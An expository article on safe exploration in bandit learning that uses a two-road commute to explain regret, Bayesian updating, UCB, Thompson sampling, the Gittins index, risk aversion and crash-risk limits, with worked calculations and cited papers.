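# Safe exploration in repeated route choice: a test model for vehicles that learn

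## Learning which road is dangerous by driving on it

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a machine learn by trial and error while keeping the harm it does within set limits. It arises in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and observing the results. The program sometimes explores, choosing an option partly to learn about it even though another looks better on present knowledge. Otherwise it exploits, choosing the option that looks best. A bad experiment that would only lose points in a video game can kill someone on a road.

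*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) contains the statement of the safe exploration problem that later papers still cite. It lists the problem among five research problems about accidents in machine learning, and asks how to keep exploratory actions from having consequences, some of them irrecoverable, that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. Ten years later, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) write in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that typical algorithms often disregard safety entirely while they learn, and that this could be catastrophic in applications such as autonomous driving.

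A vehicle that makes the same journey every day is about the simplest case that contains the whole problem of safe exploration. The car chooses a route each day, so a trip spent on learning can be worthwhile if it improves later trips. Roads differ in danger as well as travel time, and the fastest road may not be the safest. The car learns only about the road it takes. There is no practice period in which crashes don't count, so trying an unfamiliar road can cause real harm while the car is still learning about it.

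### Two roads to work

The following sections all use the same example, which has two roads. Its numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of real crash rates.

A car drives to the same workplace 250 days a year. The known road takes 30 minutes and carries a one-in-a-million chance of a serious crash per trip. The short road takes 20 minutes. Its crash chance is fixed at either one in a million or one in a thousand, and at the start the two are equally likely.

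A car that never uses the short road wastes about 42 hours a year if that road is the harmless kind. If it is the dangerous kind, a car that commutes on it for a year has a 22% chance of at least one serious crash.

Researchers model choices like this as a bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown results and sees only the result of the option it chose. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and each option is called an arm, so here the arms are the two roads. Every choice yields a reward, a number that scores the result. For the car, the reward might be the minutes saved minus a large penalty for a crash. How large that penalty should be, and whether any number is adequate for a death, is the problem of irreparable harm.

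Commuting is already a common example in this literature. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a woman who drives to work each morning over a network of streets. She does not know the streets' average travel times, and she wants to keep her total travel time low over many trips. The model includes the risk of delay but not of injury.

The standard yardstick is regret, the total shortfall against always having made the best permitted choice. If $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm chosen on day $t$, then regret over $T$ days is

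$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right).$$

If the short road is in fact harmless, each day on the known road adds ten minutes of regret. Total regret includes every day from the first, so it counts the time lost while learning. A good learner's average regret per day shrinks towards zero.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a small example in which a learner that doesn't explore can get stuck with the worse of two options. One option always pays a half, and the other pays 1 with probability three quarters and otherwise nothing. A greedy learner tries each once and from then on takes the one with the better average so far. One time in four, the better option pays nothing on its only trial, so the learner never goes back to it and its regret grows by a quarter every round. This happens entirely because the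 learner sees only the result of the option it chose. If it saw both results each round, it would correct the error. Similarly, a car that keeps to the known road for thirty years can learn nothing about the short one.

### What a year without a crash is worth

Learning here means revising a belief about a road. The learner's belief before it sees any results is called the prior, and its belief afterwards is called the posterior. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by weighting the prior probability of each possibility by how probable the observed results would be if that possibility were true.

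Say the car takes the short road every working day for a year and nothing happens. On the dangerous version, the chance of 250 trips without a crash is $0.999^{250}$, or about 78%. On the harmless version it is 99.98%. Starting from 50%, the belief that the road is dangerous becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.999^{250}}{0.5 \times 0.999^{250} + 0.5 \times 0.999999^{250}} \approx 0.44.$$

So a year of good luck moves the belief in danger from 50% to about 44%. Longer records help, but slowly:

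| Crash-free trips on the short road | Working years | Chance of such a record if the road is dangerous | Belief that it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50% |
| 250 | 1 | 78% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 37% | 27% |
| 3,000 | 12 | 5% | 5% |

A single crash, on the other hand, would raise the car's belief that the road is dangerous to 99.9% if it came on the first trip, and to nearly that after a year without crashes. The car can therefore learn quickly that the road is dangerous only by crashing. But it measures travel time on every trip, so it learns within a week that the short road saves ten minutes, long before it knows how dangerous the road is.

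The belief also determines the risk of taking the short road tomorrow. Before the first trip, the chance of a crash there, averaged over the two possibilities, is about one in 2,000, some 500 times that of the known road. After the year of 250 trips without a crash, it is still about one in 2,300, so those trips give a driver hardly any reason to feel reassured.

### Exploration rules that take no notice of danger

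The common remedies for greed make the learner try other options. The simplest is epsilon-greedy, in which the learner picks an option at random on a small fraction of occasions, epsilon, and otherwise takes the one that looks best. With epsilon at 10%, the car would choose at random on about 25 days a year, and so take the worse-looking road on 12 or 13 of them. It would continue to do this even after a crash had shown the short road to be dangerous, because the random picks don't depend on results. Foster and Rakhlin make epsilon smaller the longer the learner is expected to continue, which makes random trips less frequent but still ignores past results when picking the road for them.

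Random trials on a real road network also produce absurd journeys. *Online Learning of Energy Consumption for Navigation of Electric Vehicles* (2021), which models energy use rather than danger, considers a milder version that picks a random stretch of road and then takes the shortest route that includes it. Even this method could send a car from New York to Boston through Los Angeles.

The more refined remedy is optimism, as in the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule. For each option, UCB computes a range of plausible average rewards, then picks the option whose range has the highest top end. An option the learner has hardly tried has a wide range and hence a high top end, so the rule tries it. UCB is excellent when judged by regret. Foster and Rakhlin show that with $A$ options and $T$ rounds, its regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{AT}$, compared with $A^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ for epsilon-greedy. The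 UCB rate is about the best any method can guarantee in the worst case.

An optimistic car judges each road by the most favourable estimate the evidence allows. By that estimate, the short road is ten minutes quicker and no more dangerous than the other, so the car takes it on the first morning. A year without a crash gives it no reason to stop. If a safe trip scores 1 and a crash scores 0, the textbook 95% confidence interval after 250 trips on one road still extends about 0.35 on either side of the estimate, while the difference to be detected is 0.001. Statisticians have sharper intervals for rare events, but as the table shows, a year of trips contains too little information for any of them to show which road is more dangerous.

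Some research on self-driving cars already uses optimistic exploration. Bai, Li and Xiong (2025), in *Multi-armed Bandit for Stochastic Shortest Path in Mixed Autonomy*, use UCB to route autonomous vehicles through simulated traffic on a local road network in Shanghai, where human drivers make conditions unpredictable. Their stated goals are to find the best route and keep computation fast, and do not include reducing crash risk.

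A third rule, Thompson sampling, draws one possible state of the world from the posterior and acts as if it were true, so it picks each option about as often as that option is likely to be the best. In one example from Russo and colleagues, it gives no trials to an option that is almost certainly inferior, whereas epsilon-greedy divides its random trials equally among the options. Thompson sampling reduces wasted trials in this way, but it doesn't limit harm. If the penalty for a crash is so large that the short road is worth taking only if it is harmless, the rule will still send the car there on about half of mornings at first.

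Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016, about learning systems in general, that rules which explore at random or assume untried options are good "make no attempt to avoid these dangerous situations". They added that more sophisticated exploration might be worse, since a learner that follows a bad plan consistently over a long stretch can do more damage than one that acts at random. They suggested that a little prior knowledge can help a great deal. In their example, someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer. For a road, the equivalent of the book would be a crash record or a survey of its bends.

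Practitioners often use the simpler method of writing the prohibition into the program. A robot helicopter, for example, can be programmed to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues point out that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand. A designer can forbid a road she knows is under water, but the method doesn't help when the car is supposed to find out which road is dangerous.

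### A limit on risk and somewhere to fall back to

Defining safe exploration for the car requires a risk limit, the highest chance, or average amount, of harm per trip that the designer accepts. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) studies a bandit problem based only on this idea. Each pull of an arm either does harm or does not, and an arm is unsafe if its chance of harm exceeds a number the designer has set. If the limit for the two roads is one in 100,000, the known road is within it, and the short road is within it in one version and above it in the other. A natural measure of a learner is its unsafe-trip count, the number of trips it makes on roads whose true risk is above the limit.

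Regret still matters, but less than safety. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) lets a learner perform poorly for a while but requires it to be safe in every episode, including the early ones. The safety requirement is a budget for the expected harm in an episode, which corresponds to the risk limit. The learner tries new behaviour only while the harm so far, plus a pessimistic forecast of the harm to come, stays under the budget. Otherwise, a cautious policy prepared in advance takes over.

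That policy is a fallback, an option known in advance to be safe. Safe exploration is difficult without one. Murali and colleagues note that a learner with no information about danger cannot certify any place as safe, so nothing would constrain its first move. They therefore assume a starting region that the designer knows to be safe. The car's fallback is to take the known road or stay at home.

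But a fallback only says where to retreat. It does not say how to find out about anything else. Murali and colleagues get outwards from their safe region by assuming that danger changes gradually from one place to the next, at a rate with a known ceiling, so that measurements here say something about the ground over there. Russo and colleagues have a comparable rule for caution, which allows only actions whose expected reward clears some floor and readmits an excluded action if experience with similar ones improves its prospects. Neither helps with the two roads as I have not linked them in any way

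A car learns nothing about the short road from a thousand trips on the known one, so a car that follows the caution rule never takes the short road.

*Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2023) describes the general problem. Trying an option that has not been shown to be safe may break the limit, and this risk is greatest at the beginning, when every option is untested. In the two-road example, either the car never tries the short road, or its designer accepts an even chance that the first trip on it is unsafe. Only outside information, such as the crash record mentioned above, can improve those odds before the car sets out.

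### Choosing the road and driving the car

The same 2023 paper gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses its way through a series of waypoints and must stay in its lane at every moment, not just on average, even if the safe route takes longer. Its formal measure of risk is the variance of the results, not the chance of a crash. The example combines route choice (picking the waypoints) with vehicle control (staying in the lane). These are better treated separately, and most of the work on safe learning for cars concerns control. For instance, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, teach a vehicle to cross intersections and use predictions of what other vehicles will do to block dangerous moves while it learns.

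Bandit and control problems also differ mathematically. In a bandit problem, as Murali and colleagues explain, the learner can try any option it has certified as safe, whatever it tried before. In control, each move determines which moves are possible next, so a safe position is useful only if a safe path leads to it and away from it. A car in the middle of an intersection, for example, has to continue from there. Choosing a road each morning is closer to a bandit problem, because the car starts from the same driveway every day, provided that the previous day's trip ended safely.

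The best-known deaths linked to learning vehicles involved failures in controlling the car, not a car trying out a road to see how dangerous it was. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) uses two of them to test the 2016 account of safe exploration against real events. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. In May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed fatally near Williston, Florida, after it failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky.

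Still, the cases are relevant to route choice in two ways. The woman in Tempe had no part in the experiment, and a car that explores a dangerous road also puts people other than its passengers at risk. The cases also show how a fallback can fail. Uber had a human operator on board, but the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could review what operators did but rarely did so, and US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe conclude that the weakness lay more in the people and routines around the safety feature than in the feature itself.

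Control also matters in the two-road example because the chance of a crash depends on the car and how it is driven, as well as on the road. A car with a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing on a road would have a different chance if it handled blind bends better. The example holds the driving fixed, so that each road has one crash chance for the car to learn.

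## A commuter choosing daily between a known road and an unknown one

Transport economists have analysed a version of the two-road problem in which the only harm is delay. Chancelier, De Lara and de Palma (2007), in *Risk Aversion, Road Choice, and the One-Armed Bandit Problem*, study a driver who chooses every day between a road with a fixed travel time and a road with a random one. The bandit is "one-armed" because the driver has only the random road to learn about. Their practical aim is to understand how much a traffic information service would help drivers who dislike risk and learn from experience.

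Say the known road always takes 20 minutes, while the random road takes 10 minutes on a fast day and 22 on a slow one. The driver knows these three figures from the start. He doesn't know how often fast days come, only that the chance is the same every day. He picks roads so as to make

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^{t}\, u(x_t)\right]$$

as large as possible, where $x_t$ is his travel time on day $t$ and $u$ is his utility, a score for how good a trip of that length is to him. The discount factor $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later trips count for less than today's. For a risk-neutral driver every minute matters equally. For a risk-averse driver each extra minute of delay hurts more than the one before, so he will accept a somewhat longer average trip if it is more predictable.

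Nobody crashes in this model. The worst result of trying the random road is a trip two minutes longer than usual. The driver knows this before he sets out, and a few fast days make up for it. He also learns something useful every time he takes that road, whereas a driver on the short road in the crash example could make a thousand trips without a crash and so never observe the outcome that matters most.

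The 2007 paper compares four drivers who differ only in what they know. The table gives calculated travel times for a risk-neutral driver and a random road that is fast on 30% of days.

| Driver | What he knows in the morning | Average trip in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Visionary | Today's travel time on the random road | 17 minutes |
| Fully informed | The chance of a fast day, but not whether today is one | 18.4 minutes |
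| Globally informed | All past travel times on the random road, including days when he wasn't on it | 18.4 minutes |
| Locally informed | Past travel times only for the days he took the random road | 18.4 minutes, or 20 if he has given the road up |

Only the locally informed driver faces a bandit problem, because only he has to use the random road to find out about it.

### Four slow days

If the chance of a fast day is $p$, the random road takes $10p + 22(1-p)$ minutes on average. This is less than 20 minutes when $p$ is above 1/6, so a risk-neutral driver who knew $p$ would then take the random road.

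Suppose the locally informed driver starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ trips on the random road, $s$ of them fast, his estimate of the chance that the next will be fast is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. On the first morning this estimate is 1/2, which makes the expected trip 16 minutes, and he takes the random road. If that trip is slow, the estimate falls to 1/3, and further slow trips bring it to 1/4, 1/5 and then 1/6.

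A driver who looks only one day ahead stops taking the random road if the first four days on it are slow. Both roads then have an expected time of exactly 20 minutes, and he breaks the tie by taking the known one. If he broke ties the other way, he would stop after one more slow day.

Now suppose that the road is actually fast on 30% of days, and so saves him 1.6 minutes a trip on average. The chance that the first four days are all slow is $0.7^4$, or 24%. A fast day early on keeps him on the road longer, but he still leaves if only one of his first ten trips is fast, or only two of his first sixteen. Counting all such runs, he gives up the better road about 33% of the time. When he does, he loses nearly seven hours over a year of 250 working days.

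The commuter never goes back to a road he has stopped using. Like the greedy learner in Foster and Rakhlin's example, he gets no new results from it, so his belief doesn't change and he makes the same choice every morning.

If the unknown road is fast on only 5% of days, a driver who has a lucky start on it will keep meeting slow days until he goes back to the known road. The only lasting mistake he can make is to give up the unknown road when it is the better one.

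The globally informed driver also switches to the known road after four slow days, but he still hears about the random road's next fast day. His estimate then rises from 1/6 to about 2/7, depending on how many more slow days he has heard of in the meantime. Sooner or later it passes 1/6 again and he returns to the random road. In the long run his estimate settles at the true 30%. Because the information reaches him whichever road he takes, he has no reason to explore, and he can do no better than to pick the road that looks best for that day. A fleet of cars that pool their results has some of this advantage, as long as at least one of them still uses the random road.

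Computer scientists have found the same trap outside road choice. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) studies a sequence of people who each choose once, after seeing what happened to those before them, and who take whichever option looks better. It proves that all but a few of them can end up choosing the worse option, and the proof extends to people who start from a prior and update it properly. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a positive chance of this kind of failure as typical for bandit problems, and notes that the chance can be substantial even if the learner begins with many samples of each option. The 2023 results also cover learners who judge uncertain options pessimistically, and show why pessimism is a poor way to explore.

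### What one more trip is worth

The driver who looks only one day ahead never explores, but one who plans further ahead does. Suppose this second driver has made five trips on the random road, all slow, so that his estimate is 1/7, and his discount factor is 0.9. One more trip on the random road has an expected time of about 20.3 minutes, which is 0.3 minutes longer than the known road. But the day has one chance in seven of being fast. His estimate would then rise to 1/4 and the expected trip would fall to 19 minutes, saving one minute on every later day. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the days from tomorrow onwards are together worth nine days like today. One chance in seven of saving nine minutes is worth about 1.3 minutes, more than four times the expected 0.3-minute loss, so he takes the random road.

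This calculation considers only one simple plan, which is to try the road once more and then either stay on it or leave for good. The best plan may involve several more trials, with the decision to stop depending on how they turn out. In the 1970s John Gittins and his colleague D. M. Jones found a way to compare all such plans at once. For each option they define a number, now called the Gittins index. It is the highest average reward per trip that the driver can get from that option by using it for a while and stopping at a well-chosen moment, with later trips discounted in both the total reward and the number of trips. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, write it as

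$$\nu(x) = \max_{\tau>0}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^{t}\, r(X_t)\,\middle|\, X_0=x\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\beta^{t}\,\middle|\, X_0=x\right]}.$$

Here $x$ is what the driver believes about the road now, $X_t$ is what he will believe after $t$ more trips on it, and $r(X_t)$ is the reward he then expects from the next trip. The stopping time $\tau$ may depend only on the results he has seen by then.

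Each day, the driver takes the road with the highest index. No other rule gives a higher expected discounted reward. This rule is also much easier to apply than a search through all possible sequences of choices, because the driver can work out each road's index without looking at the other roads. With ten roads that can each be in a hundred states, a direct solution has to handle $100^{10}$ combinations of states, while the index rule needs ten separate calculations on a hundred states each.

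The known road's index equals its reward, since there is nothing to learn about it. We can put both roads on one scale by counting a slow day as 0 and a fast day as 1. A fast day saves 12 minutes compared with a slow one, and the known road saves 2, so the known road scores 2/12, the same 1/6 as before.

The random road's index is harder to compute because there are infinitely many possible records of fast and slow days. The tutorial *The Gittins Index* (2025) therefore refers readers to methods that approximate or bound it. *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* (Katehakis and Derman, 1985) gives tables for medical treatments that either work or fail, starting from the same family of priors. Its figures apply directly to the random road if a fast day counts as a success and a slow day as a failure. The next table rescales these figures to run from 0 to 1, and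 its first row is the estimate used by the driver who looks one day ahead.

| Discount factor | Index before the first trip | After four slow days | After nine slow days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one day ahead) | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.184 | 0.097 |
| 0.75 | 0.621 | 0.207 | 0.107 |
| 0.9 | 0.703 | 0.249 | 0.127 |

The driver stays on the random road while its index is above 0.167. After four slow days, all three drivers who plan ahead are still on it, and the more patient ones are further from leaving. After nine slow days, all three have left. Even a fast day then would only raise the estimate to 1/6, where the random road is no better than the known one.

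With a discount factor of 0.9, the driver abandons the unknown road between the seventh and ninth slow day. On a road that is fast 30% of the time, the chance that the first nine days are all slow is 4%, compared with 24% for the first four. A driver who plans ahead is therefore much less likely to abandon a good road permanently, but it can still happen.

A discount factor of 0.9 is also rather low for a commuter. Katehakis and Derman interpret the factor in terms of the chance that the experiment ends after any given trial, so 0.9 would suit a driver with a one-in-ten chance each day of changing jobs. A driver who expects to make the same trip for years would keep trying the unknown road for longer.

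Even the best possible rule can leave a driver on the worse road for ever, because it is best only on average over his prior, which includes many roads that really are slow. After nine slow days on the random road, he should still put the chance that it is the better one at about 16%. He leaves it anyway because he expects to lose more time by testing it further than he would save.

The proof that the index rule is optimal requires an option to stay frozen while nobody is using it, one of the conditions Chakravorty and Mahajan list. The driver's beliefs about the random road must be the same when he comes back as when he left. This condition also makes the loss permanent. If he could hear about the road from others, or if the road changed in his absence, the rule would no longer be guaranteed to be the best one. The standard model also has no penalty for changing roads. Malekipirbazari adds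 one for a risk-averse decision maker in *Optimizing sequential decision-making under risk*, and describes the combination of risk aversion and a switching penalty as largely unexplored.

### Whether dislike of risk shortens exploration

In the 2007 analysis, a more risk-averse driver explores for less time, and the two-outcome example shows why. Suppose the driver's displeasure grows with the square of his travel time. A slow day then scores $-484$, the known road $-400$ and a fast day $-100$. The known road scores 84 points above a slow day, and a fast day scores 384 points above a slow day, so the break-even chance of a fast day rises from 0.167 to 0.219. The rest of the problem is unchanged, and the index table still applies with this higher threshold. The driver who looks one day ahead now leaves after three slow days at the start instead of four. On the road that is fast 30% of the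 time, he has a 34% chance of leaving right after the first three days. That road is still better than the known one by his squared measure, so his risk aversion has made him more likely to abandon a road he would want to keep using.

The same three economists, Chancelier, De Lara and de Palma, later proved a more general version in *Risk aversion in expected intertemporal discounted utilities bandit problems* (2009). They show that a decision maker who is more risk averse, meaning one with a more concave utility function, is more likely to choose the safe option.

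Novák and Willems (2018), in *A Note on Optimal Experimentation under Risk Aversion*, answer the 2009 paper with a case in which the reverse happens. In their model the safe option pays an amount $s$ at random moments, on average once per unit of time. The risky option is either good or bad. A good one pays $h$ at an average rate of $\lambda$ times per unit of time, and a bad one never pays. While no payment comes, the decision maker becomes steadily less confident that the option is good, and he gives it up when his belief falls below

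$$p^* = \frac{(r/\lambda)\,u(s)}{(r/\lambda+1)\,\bigl(\lambda u(h)-u(s)\bigr)+(r/\lambda)\,u(s)},$$

where $r$ measures his impatience. A lower cutoff means that he keeps trying for longer. If $h$ is larger than $s$, the more risk-averse person has the higher cutoff and stops sooner, as in the earlier papers. If $h$ is smaller than $s$ but comes often enough to be worth having, he has the lower cutoff and explores for longer.

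An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. The safe option pays 2 at a time, $r$ is 1, and one person is risk-neutral while the other's utility is the square root of each payment. Both versions of the risky option below pay an average of 3 per unit of time if they are good.

| A good risky option pays | Risk-neutral person gives up below a belief of | Risk-averse person gives up below |
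|---|---|---|
| 4 at a time, at a rate of 0.75 | 53% | 90% |
| 1 at a time, at a rate of 3 | 33% | 18% |

Novák and Willems attribute the reversal partly to learning. When payments come quickly, a short trial settles whether the option is good, and a risk-averse person values removing that uncertainty. The abstract of the journal version, *A note on optimal experimentation under risk aversion* (2018), gives this as the reason for the result. The formula suggests that learning matters less than the abstract implies. If the decision maker is so impatient that information is worthless to him, the cutoff becomes $u(s)/(\lambda u(h))$, and when $h$ is smaller than $s$ it still falls as risk aversion rises. The reversal occurs because a risk-averse person in this model prefers many small payments to a few large ones, and here the risky option has the small payments. Fast learning makes that preference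 easier to act on.

The two results are therefore consistent. Novák and Willems point out that an assumption in the 2009 theorem limits it to cases where the risky option offers the larger reward, and they reach the same conclusion in those cases. Their result also holds if a bad option occasionally gives a reward, as a bad road occasionally has a fast day.

The commuter is on the 2007 side of this line. He makes one trip a day whichever road he takes, so he can't make up for a smaller saving on the unknown road by getting it more often. He has no reason to use that road unless a fast day on it beats an ordinary day on the known road. Compared with a slow day on the unknown road, a fast day there saves 12 minutes and the known road saves 2, so the larger saving is on the riskier road. More risk aversion therefore means less exploration in daily road choice.

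Novák and Willems warn designers of learning software that the same adjustment could backfire where results come quickly, as in online advertising, by making a program more likely to choose the risky option. They also warn against judging people's dislike of risk from the risks they take while still learning. Even in the commuter's case, where risk aversion works in the expected direction, a driver who returns to the random road after six slow days may dislike delay as much as one who left after four, but expect to make the journey for longer. The same ambiguity affects any experiment that infers people's attitudes to risk from how soon they avoid a road after a bad day.

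## Learning with a limit on risk: how many dangerous trips the algorithms allow

The commuter in the last section scored every trip on a single scale, so a few fast days could make up for a slow one. Putting crashes on the same scale would mean deciding how many minutes a crash is worth. The alternative is to record two results for each trip, a reward (here, the time saved) and a harm (crash or no crash), and to limit only the harm. In this kind of bandit, each arm (here, a road) has an average reward $\mu$ and an average harm $\nu$, which is the road's crash chance. At the start, the learner is given the risk limit $\alpha$ but not $\mu$ or $\nu$ for any arm. It looks for the arm with the highest $\mu$ among those whose $\nu$ is no higher than $\alpha$.

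The risk limit for the two roads in this section is one in 10,000 per trip. The dangerous version of the short road has ten times that risk.

### What the limit applies to

A limit of one in 10,000 allows very different driving depending on whether it covers the total number of crashes, a random choice between roads, or every single trip. *Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) shows this with an example of two arms, one that gives a reward of 1/2 and never does harm, and one that gives a reward of 1 and does harm every time. If the limit is 10% of the total over 250 choices, the best plan is to take the harmful arm 25 times and the harmless one for the rest. A learner with low regret has to follow that plan closely, so it keeps taking the harmful arm long after it has identified which one does harm.

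The same happens with the roads. Over 10,000 trips, a total limit allows one expected crash. The known road uses up about a hundredth of that allowance. Even if it were certain that the short road was dangerous, a car could still take it 991 times, or about one trip in ten, without breaking the limit.

*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) applies its limit in every round, but to a lottery over the arms rather than to the arm the lottery picks. In the two-arm example, the best permitted lottery gives the harmful arm a 10% chance in each round. In the road example, the car takes the dangerous road on about one morning in ten, indefinitely. A passenger on one of those mornings runs a one-in-a-thousand risk, which the safer mornings do not reduce.

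Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Invariable Bayesian Safety*, defend a limit of this kind for a recommendation system that serves a different person each round. Every person's expected result must be at least as good as a known safe option, given the information the system has at the time. The system may still pick an option that looks worse than the safe one if it mixes it with a good one. For example, if the safe option is worth 0, the system could pick an option with an expected value of −1 with probability two thirds and an option worth +2 with probability one third. Without such mixing, the system could never learn about options that look bad at first.

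On the roads, this idea would permit quite a lot of exploration. On the first morning, the chance of a crash on the short road, averaged over its two versions, is about one in 2,000, so a lottery within the limit could choose that road about one time in five. But in the model of Bahar and colleagues, a single try permanently reveals an option's value, whereas one crash-free trip on the short road reveals almost nothing. The car would have to keep choosing its road by lottery, with passengers aboard, for years.

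Conservative bandits limit the loss of reward instead of a separate harm. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduced them for a company that wants to try new strategies but must keep its revenue above a baseline at all times. The baseline, as *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) defines it, is a fraction of what a familiar default arm would have earned. If the fraction is 90% and the default arm earns $\mu_0$ a trip, then after every trip $t$ the total must satisfy

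$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_{A_s} \;\ge\; 0.9\, t\, \mu_0,$$

where $A_s$ is the arm taken on trip $s$. Suppose that the worst possible trip is worth nothing. Nine trips on the known road then earn the car one experiment on the tenth. This is a sensible rule for delay, because a commuter who is usually on time can afford to be late now and then. It is a poor rule for crashes, since nine uneventful trips don't compensate anyone for a crash on the tenth. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter version in which each single action must reach the required fraction. That stops the learner from saving up for an experiment, but the only harm it recognises is still a low reward.

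Gangrade and Saligrama (2025) call this saving up "banking" safety in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*. To prevent it, they add up only the amounts by which rounds exceed the limit, so careful rounds earn no credit. *Data-Dependent Regret Bounds for Constrained MABs* (2025) does the same, but calculates each round's excess from the lottery. By that measure, the plan of taking the dangerous road one morning in ten has no violations.

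The limit that matches the risk limit in the two-road example is the one Chen and colleagues prefer, which applies to the arm actually taken. Their motive is clinical trials. Alternating a useless placebo with an effective but harmful dose may look acceptable on average, but each patient gets only one of them. They measure a learner by

$$\mathcal{R}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\left(\mu^*-\mu_{A_t},\;\nu_{A_t}-\alpha\right),$$

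where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm within the limit. A high reward can't cancel the charge for an unsafe arm. If the short road is dangerous, the best plan under this measure never uses it.

*Safety by Design* (2026) limits the harm that actually occurs in each round, rather than the average harm, and lets the designer set the tolerated chance of exceeding that limit. This matters for harms that come in degrees, such as hard braking, where an acceptable average can include a few very bad trips. The two kinds of limit are equivalent for crashes, which either happen or don't, because the tolerated chance of exceeding the limit is then the highest permitted chance of a crash.

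### Keeping a road until its record rules it out

Chen and colleagues call their algorithm doubly optimistic because it uses the favourable end of the plausible range for both reward and risk. The car first takes each road once. Each morning after that, it uses each road's record to calculate the lowest plausible crash chance, and sets aside the roads where even that is above the limit. It takes the remaining road with the highest plausible reward, then adds the day's travel time and any crash to that road's record.

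"Plausible" has an exact meaning here. Say the car has made $N$ trips on a road and a share $\hat\nu$ of them ended in a crash. A lower crash chance $q$ remains plausible on day $t$ as long as

$$N\, d(\hat\nu\,\|\,q) \le \ln\!\left(t(\ln t)^3\right), \qquad d(a\,\|\,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $d(a\,\|\,b)$ measures how much evidence an average trip provides against a crash chance of $b$ when the true chance is $a$. The right-hand side of the inequality is the amount of evidence the rule requires, which rises slowly as the days pass.

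A crash-free record is never enough to rule out a road. The next table applies the formula to a car that has taken the short road on almost every trip.

| Trips on the short road | Average number of crashes if it is dangerous | Crashes needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 11 |

In the first section, one crash was enough to make the danger almost certain, because the car's model allowed only two crash rates. The doubly optimistic rule works without this restriction. It also has to avoid discarding good roads by mistake over an unlimited number of days, so it requires a lot of evidence before discarding a road.

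Even then, the car may return to the short road, because the record of an unused road stays the same while the amount of evidence the algorithm requires keeps rising. If the eleventh crash happened on trip 10,000, the car would return after about 4,700 trips on the known road.

Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected unsafe-trip count. For a road that is over the limit but has a better reward than any permitted road, the leading term of the bound over $T$ trips is

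$$\frac{\ln T}{d(\nu\,\|\,\alpha)}.$$

For the dangerous short road, $d(0.001\,\|\,0.0001)$ is about 0.0014, and $\ln 10{,}000$ is about 9.2. Dividing the second by the first gives about 6,600 unsafe trips out of 10,000. At one crash per thousand trips, the expected number of crashes is between six and seven.

This figure is the main part of an upper bound, not a forecast. The full bound is higher because it includes other terms, for which the theorem gives only a growth rate. Those terms matter at this scale, since the table shows that a car with average luck would still be using the short road at trip 10,000.

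A better algorithm would not reduce the number of unsafe trips much. Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound for any algorithm that rarely takes the wrong arm in the long run, whatever the arms are like. For the short road, this lower bound has the same leading term as the upper bound. Every tenfold increase in the number of trips adds about 1,600 unsafe trips, because collecting the extra evidence takes that many. An algorithm can make fewer unsafe trips only by doing badly in some other case. For example, a car that never tries the short road does badly when that road is harmless.

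The guarantee gets weaker as a road's risk approaches the limit. If the short road had a crash chance of two in 10,000, twice the limit, the leading term would be about 238,000 trips, so the bound would give no guarantee over 10,000 trips. Chen and colleagues had a milder version of this problem in simulations based on an arthritis drug trial, where between 16% and 29% of patients had infections, depending on the dose. They chose a limit of 21%. With a limit of 20%, they expected to need about 100,000 rounds just to bring a dose with a 20.9% infection rate below a third of all choices.

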